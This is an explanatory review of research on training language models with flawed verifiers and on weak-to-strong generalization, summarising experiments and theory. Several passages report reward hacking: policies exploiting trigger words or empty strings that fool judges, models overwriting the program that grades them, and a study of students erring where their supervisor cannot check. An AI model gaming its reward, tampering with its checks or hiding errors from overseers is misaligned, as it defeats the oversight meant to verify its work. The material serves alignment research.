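Suppose the verifier accepts a share FPR of wrong answers and rejects a share FNR of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects the verdict. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever reward the two have in common and leaves the difference between them,

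J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

If both error rates are 20%, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference between them, is 0.6. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means over a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the model gets a problem wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. With small training steps, p changes at a rate proportional to

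−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Only J can change the sign of this expression. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, training makes it worse until it is always wrong. The model must solve the problem at least occasionally at first, because training can't reinforce answers the model never produces.

The slowdown grows as the model improves, because the errors also affect σ. With both error rates at 20%, a model that is wrong half the time learns at 60% of the speed it would reach with a perfect verifier. This falls to 41% when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and to 15% when it is wrong 1% of the time. With a KL penalty, training settles where the penalty and the reward balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point, however long training continues.

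### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random and ran each setting five times without a KL penalty. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
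| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning reversed where the formula predicted it would. The formula also explains why the two settings with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the signal is about 2.3 times as strong in the first case. However, training lasted only two passes through the data, which is too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

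Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of questions, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study from the survey, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. A short follow-up with clipping recovered about 6 points.

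It also matters which verdicts flip together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each flip reversed every test result for a group of answers. This negates every advantage in the group, so flipping 20% of groups reduces the average signal to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one. The average test score stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0 at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

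At a flip rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered the best score by 0.9 points, flipping individual answers lowered it by 3.6 points, and flipping individual test results lowered it by 4.6 points. The two larger losses come from only two runs each. The average reward for a given answer is the same in all three cases, but flips within a group can change how its answers rank.

Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a 15% noise threshold for RLVR, although later papers cite the study as evidence that RLVR tolerates that much. At a 20% flip rate, their confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. They also drew new flips each time a problem appeared, so their experiment doesn't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake whenever it grades a given problem.

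### Delay, plateau and collapse

A model can learn to produce whatever triggers a verifier's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. They added specific mistakes to the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems and four answers per problem.

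| Verifier's mistake | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No mistakes | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
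| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level of clean training. The term fits only loosely for OLMo with random rejections, which was still 13.5 points behind clean training when training stopped.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers, and its accuracy improved as well.

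In a plateau, accuracy improves and then levels off below the clean result. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. If the verifier accepts all four answers to a problem, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The J formula can't explain why accuracy eventually falls in a collapse. The verifier that looked for "python" never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 − FPR and could not drop below zero. Yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, but this verifier accepted one kind of wrong answer every time.

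Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Their task is much simpler than most practical uses of RLVR, and real verifiers may have several interacting faults.

### Which triggers cause collapse

Along with the rewarded word, the models adopted a style of answering that usually goes with it. When the word was "certainly", the model began with it and then gave an ordinary solution, which was mostly correct. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. The verifier accepted such wrong answers, so training replaced step-by-step arithmetic with made-up program output.

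To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Suppose half of all answers are right, so that right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If 70% of the answers containing a phrase are right, its conditional advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If only 20% are right, it is −0.6.

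They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. These four examples show the typical outcomes.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat its instructions |
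| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct solutions |

A phrase that usually accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start. If it is rare, correct solutions spread faster and the phrase disappears. A phrase that usually accompanies right answers can spread even if it starts out rare, because training already favours those answers. Once nearly every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything and learning stops.

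Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests why the initial frequency matters. They show that when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, GRPO increases the most common kind fastest until it crowds out the others. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts earns as much as a right one, so it should also crowd out the others if it starts out most common.

A trigger can do harm only if the model also produces it during training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word did no harm.

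The trigger also has to work reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger and training was close to ideal. Egashira and colleagues don't explain this result. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on whether answers are actually correct, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works.

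Average rewards offer a better explanation. If the trigger works half the time, a made-up program output earns an average reward of about 0.5, so ordinary arithmetic earns more once the model gets more than half of its sums right. If the trigger works 80% of the time, arithmetic earns more only above 80% accuracy, which takes longer to reach. This fits Qwen's results in the 80% setting, where accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about step 100.

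A verifier's initial error rate can be a misleading guide to the model's final accuracy. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted approximate answers, so that the verifier accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the model's final accuracy was lower. They suggest that the one-sided reward systematically pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low.

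### Model judges

Model judges have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that some judges accept a single colon or a generic opening phrase as a correct answer. Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted such strings 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time, though both models are now old. In training with a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

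In another study from the survey, Li and colleagues trained a policy on maths problems with a model judge, and five of ten runs collapsed. In most of these, the policy learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers. Retraining the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses across two data sets. But a new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

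An imperfect judge can still train a policy well if it is accurate enough. Plesner and colleagues replaced their test program with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 after 39 steps, then declined while the judge's ratings rose, much like the over-optimization of reward models. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge was wrong about a larger share of the results it accepted. Each judge trained only one policy, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

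Some training environments let the model change the verifier. The survey describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Their first attempts to overwrite it failed and the models went back to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its outputs and solving 1.2% of the problems.

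### Test suites with gaps

Errors in code test suites are also persistent, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on training. The original MBPP has about three tests per problem, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the verifier, with five 400-step runs per verifier.

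Gaps in the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but these persistent false positives had almost no effect on what the model could do. On new problems, the models trained with the additional tests were only 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

The model seems to have found no general trick to learn. The share of wrongly accepted programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and it didn't grow even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help with the next, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

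Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives and found that about 48% of the programs were truly wrong, while the rest only appeared wrong because of quirks in the test suites. The share was 45% and 63% for two other small models. A check that takes little compute also showed, before training, where false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that the verifier later rewarded.

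These results cover short programs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might find gaps that these models missed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker, allowed several attempts, found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems.

### Training against an exact score

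For most realistic tasks, nobody knows the true value of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that value. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. Its score penalises explanations that omit relevant features or add irrelevant ones.

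The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this score and against several flawed versions of it. Before training, they measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. The model's true score at the start was 0.73.

| What the verifier rewards | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
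| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 20.8% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.69 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the explanation | 50.4% | 0.71 |
| The exact score, with 5% of features misread at random | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| The exact score, with 15% of features misread at random | 14.3% | 0.68 and 0.65 |

The second and third verifiers in the table don't detect padding, so the model learned to cite more features. In one explanation it cited eight when only three mattered. On new requests, the second verifier gave the trained model a score of 0.94, when its true score was 0.67. Training with the verifier that checked only the decision plateaued because the model already got the decisions right, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

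Random misreading did more harm here than the J formula would suggest. When each feature had a 15% chance of being misread, the model ended below its starting score. The formula covers verdicts on whole answers, but a 15% error rate on each of ten features distorts about 80% of explanations.

Verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, when both had the same rate of ranking errors and the same share of steps with a learning signal. In ten further runs with different software and models, the second verifier again lowered the true score every time, and the drop was clear in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also tested one language model as a judge. It ranked explanations fairly accurately and tended to underrate them,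 and the policy trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact score.

### Tolerable or destructive?

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough in their paper's title, while Zhu and Kang (2026) titled theirs *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two papers study different errors. Zhu and Kang replaced entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model had given. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it.

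Two answer keys with the same number of mistakes can affect training differently, depending on which wrong answers they contain. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 12 in 50% of attempts, 15 in 30%, and various other numbers in the remaining 20%. If the key mistakenly lists 9,999, the verifier rejects every attempt, all advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the key lists 15, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. J for this question is then 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6, so training makes the model worse at it.

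This also explains why Zhu and Kang could not repair the damage with a method that corrects for a known error rate. Such methods rescale the learning signal as if every question had the same J. They worked in experiments with random flips, but with Zhu and Kang's answer key, J was positive for some questions and negative for others.

The losses measured in the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Lv and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered MATH-500 scores by 3.8 points, and Zhu and Kang found that replacing the entire answer key lowered them by 9.0. Both losses are far smaller than the collapse caused by the "python" trigger.

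Some of the evidence for tolerance may depend on the choice of model. The survey describes an experiment in which completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved because it had seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the model's existing ability. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

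### Repairing the training signal

Developers can't find accepted errors by examining the verifier's verdicts more closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two possible worlds. Every answer the verifier accepts is right in one world, and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model develops in the same way and the training records are identical. A monitor that reads only these records will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds.

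They also derive the conditions under which accepted errors become a larger share of accepted answers. Growth in this share tends to reinforce itself, because the more accepted errors the model produces, the more they influence each update. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose steadily when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

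The same thing happened to Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model whose task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last digits but wrong earlier ones. Before RLVR, the researchers trained the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. The verifier accepts all the right answers in this mix and 43% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.57 and the random-error formula predicts improvement. After RLVR, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were right.

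Moya and colleagues then added audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method adjusts each update to make the known errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. If the verifier never rejects correct answers, each accepted error removed this way is replaced by a correct answer. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The formal guarantee requires audits of all the accepted errors that the model might produce, so it doesn't cover the 95.2% result.

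Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, occasionally replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one. Doing this on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect one.

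## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Audits and occasional perfect verdicts need someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones. When a task is too hard for its supervisors, developers may have only flawed labels, and the model must become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Neural networks can sometimes do this, but success depends heavily on which examples are mislabeled.

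### Image classifiers that learn from mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on a fixed set of correctly labelled images plus increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network recognised over 90% of new digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy stayed above 85% with 10 random labels for every correct one.

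A random label is sometimes right by chance. With 100 random labels per clean one, about 10.9% of the labels on each digit are correct and each of the nine wrong digits gets 9.9%, so the right label is still the most common by one percentage point. That small lead is enough because random mistakes largely cancel in training, but more noise requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

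Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise biased towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. The bias made little difference as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any other. When one wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50%, as would be expected from guessing between the two.

The uneven noise was still random error, because the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. Rolnick and colleagues also explicitly assume that no adversary chooses the labels.

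### The dispute over human raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters make predictable errors that are simple to describe. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and a system that learned the ratings perfectly would learn to produce whatever raters wrongly approve of. In an online debate about this claim, one side cited the MNIST result against it. They argued that if a network can tolerate twenty noisy labels for every clean one, even when the noise favours certain mistakes, biased human ratings should reduce accuracy only slightly.

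The other side replied that the right label was still the most common one in the experiment. A classifier outputs the label to which it assigns the highest probability, so a wrong label that appears in a large minority of cases doesn't change its output. Accuracy should drop to about 50% when the wrong label is as common as the right one, as it did, and should approach zero once the wrong label is more common. Yudkowsky's claim is about questions that most raters get wrong.

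The first side answered that a mistake raters make often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and simple error, and the network mostly ignored it. They also argued that if the classifier simply picked the most common label, accuracy should have stayed flat until the correct label tied with a wrong one. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, accuracy instead fell steadily as random labels were added. One possible reason is that the network had too little data to identify the most common label reliably.

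The critics are right about what the experiment tested. If 70% of raters share a misconception about a medicine, the wrong answer is the most common label. But the experiment doesn't show how often most raters are wrong, and its networks learned about digits only from the labels. A large language model trains on a great deal of text about medicine before it trains on any ratings, and might give the right answer despite them.

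### How weak-to-strong experiments work

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether such prior knowledge can overcome a supervisor's mistakes. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed for most tasks, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. Each experiment has three steps:

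1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs if the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

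PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right on 56.6% of test images. A newer vision model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The PGR is therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 41.5%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

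The student can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels alone. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked for. The labels only need to indicate which of the student's existing representations matches the task.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

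| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
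| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and rarely over 20% | Training the student first on the text of the answers, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term adds a reward to the training objective for confident predictions by the student, even when they contradict the label. It worked mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. No method helped on every task. Ordinary training did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human preferences, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further improvements would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

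Students did copy some mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. More data can therefore lead the student to copy more of the supervisor's errors.

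Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The online debate over human raters also depended on this finding. One critic estimated from the graphs that a typical supervisor was right on 60% of the language questions, and that the student agreed with it on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Each question had two possible answers, so agreeing with a wrong label meant being wrong. The student was therefore wrong on 6% + 28% = 34% of the questions, and the critic attributed the 28 points to copying. But many of the same questions are hard for both models, so the student would have got some of that 28% wrong even with perfect labels, and the graphs don't show how much.

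### Different errors at the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier that used a fixed list of features from a language model. It answered science questions under three kinds of supervision.

First, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its judgments exactly, and the student did little better than the supervisor. Next, the researchers randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match the first supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was then about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and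 kept the systematic ones.

The researchers then chose which labels to flip on ordinary language tasks, again holding accuracy constant. They flipped the labels on the longest questions, the shortest ones, those the strong model was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. The last choice resembles what a hostile teacher might do if it knew the student well. Results varied widely. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the strong model learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

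In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could match every label by repeating it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main experiments may be too optimistic because the students had never learned to imitate small language models. Future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. A student trained on human labels might therefore learn to predict the human's answer more easily than to give its own.

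### When disagreement measures improvement

Two theories from 2024 explain how a student can outperform its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number, such as the score of an essay. They measure error by the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. Their theorem states that

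student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student must therefore improve on the supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor's mistakes, but it needs three conditions on the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also one it can learn.
- The correct function is in that set.
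- Training finds the function in the set that comes closest to the supervisor's labels.

The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point, with the supervisor usually outside the student's set. Training moves the student to the point in that set nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

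Suppose a supervisor scores essays with an average squared error of 0.5. Of this, 0.2 comes from scoring long essays too high, and 0.3 comes from quirks unrelated to any feature the student uses. If the student can represent length, it learns the bias towards long essays but not the quirks. The misfit between the student and the supervisor's labels is then 0.3, and the student's error is 0.2. But if the whole error of 0.5 comes from length, the student fits the labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student is no more accurate than the supervisor.

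The theorem is still true in the second case, but it guarantees nothing. Someone who knows which features the student uses can cause this by making every mistake follow one of them. The developer can't detect this from a low misfit, since the misfit would also be zero if the supervisor were always right. The same problem arises with falsehoods that both models learned from similar training data.

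In experiments on synthetic data, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit. It also roughly followed the misfit when the models predicted molecules' properties and essay scores. For one set of molecules, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the theorem's conditions can't have held exactly. When Charikar and colleagues had the weaker model learn from the stronger one, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student lost, so disagreement is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the right answer.

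Charikar and colleagues say the kind of mistake may matter, for tasks with discrete answers, in ways their theorem doesn't capture. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual training loss. It also drops the requirement that the student's functions form a convex set by letting the student average k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

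### When wrong labels have well-labelled neighbours

The second theory does make an assumption about where the mistakes fall. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that the usual noise models don't describe a weaker model's labeling errors, because the weaker model gets certain examples wrong every time.

Their main example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive, but correctly labels the paraphrase "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't match both labels. If most paraphrases have the right label, the student matches more labels by giving them all the right one than by giving them all the wrong one.

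Lang and colleagues call two examples neighbours if one is, say, a paraphrase of the other. The supervisor's mistakes satisfy their expansion condition with strength c if every large enough group of correctly labelled examples has neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, in proportion to its size. With c = 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours. Let α be the supervisor's error rate for one class, such as negative reviews. If the student gives all neighbours the same answer, and under some limits on its disagreement with the supervisor,

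student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2).

For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of negative reviews, the student disagrees with it on 15%, and c is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 0.15 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2), or 11%. If the student never disagreed with the supervisor, the bound would be −4%. An error rate can't be negative, so a student that meets these conditions can't copy the supervisor exactly.

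The protection disappears if the supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar examples. Suppose it labels every positive review of a horror film as negative. Paraphrases of those reviews are still about horror films, so the wrongly labelled reviews have no correctly labelled neighbours. With c = 0, the bound is 0.15 + 0.20 = 35%, which is higher than the supervisor's error rate. A student that can recognise horror films can learn the mistake without changing its answers on any other review.

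Lang and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces every label, right or wrong, and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word.

They tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb, with a student that uses a pretrained model's representation of each text.

| Reviews | Measured expansion c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
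|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most mistakes in one class but made no net correction in the other, as expected from the measured expansion. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the formula. The researchers estimated c with a heuristic because finding the group with the least expansion is computationally intractable. They also needed the true labels to tell which of the supervisor's labels were wrong. A developer whose supervisor can't judge the task has no true labels, so can't check whether the mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours or fill a region of their own.

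### When the student's data differ from the supervisor's

The pattern of mistakes can also change between the supervisor's training and the student's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies features that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass. It then tends to misclassify the minority group of cows on a beach.

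In their analysis, the student's improvement over the supervisor depends on the minority group's share of two data sets: the one with correct labels that trained the supervisor, and the one that the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always improves on the supervisor, given enough weakly labelled examples. If they differ, the student may not improve, and any improvement shrinks as the square of the difference grows. Experiments with several benchmarks and pairs of models were consistent with this.

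Because the difference is squared, its direction doesn't matter. If the supervisor learned from few photographs of cows on beaches, a developer who collects more of them to balance the student's data can therefore reduce the improvement. Many of the added images will have wrong labels, all for the same reason. Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, using only the examples it is most confident about. This improved results in cases where the first round had failed.

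### A student that errs where its supervisor can't see

In all of these experiments, the mistakes came from the supervisor. A hostile supervisor could also give wrong labels deliberately, and the models of corrupted data cover that case if the number of wrong labels is limited. In the opposite case, the student answers well where the supervisor can judge and badly where it can't.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal whether a student's mistakes are concentrated on questions its supervisor can't reliably judge. Suppose a supervisor can reliably judge 700 of 1,000 questions, and two students each get 60 wrong, so both recover the same share of the performance gap. If the first student's mistakes are spread evenly and the second's all fall among the other 300 questions, the supervisor will notice about 42 of the first student's mistakes and none of the second's.

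*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this pattern directly. The supervisor's labels on about 4,000 comparisons were used to train the student to tell harmless answers from harmful ones. Some runs also trained the student towards a conflicting goal. In one version, a penalty pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already favoured that answer. A more realistic version added 4,000 comparisons that favoured helpful answers, since helpfulness sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

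The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer to a test question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. They looked at the questions that the student answered correctly without the conflicting goal but incorrectly with it. The deception score is the share of these questions whose answers the student's base model knew and the supervisor didn't. If there are 200 of these questions, and the base model knew the answers to 60 that the supervisor didn't, the score is 30%.

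When the student was trained on labels that included the supervisor's confidence, all scores were around 20% or higher, and some exceeded 50%. Scores rose with more capable students and fell with more capable supervisors. Experiments with models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed a similar pattern when the student was trained only on which answer the supervisor preferred. In most cases the student was still more accurate than its supervisor, so the training would have counted as a success by the usual measure.

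More capable students know more, so more of their lost questions will fall in this group by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the group. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

The evidence doesn't establish that the student used knowledge of its supervisor, because the same pattern can arise without it. A supervisor's labels are least reliable on questions it doesn't know the answer to, so they counteract a competing goal least on those questions. If the supervisor is 95% sure that an answer is harmless, a slight push towards the other answer won't change the student's choice, but at 55% it may. The added penalty also applied only when the student already leaned towards the harmful answer, which is more likely where the labels are wrong or uncertain. On this reading, the errors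 on the lost questions are selected rather than strategic.

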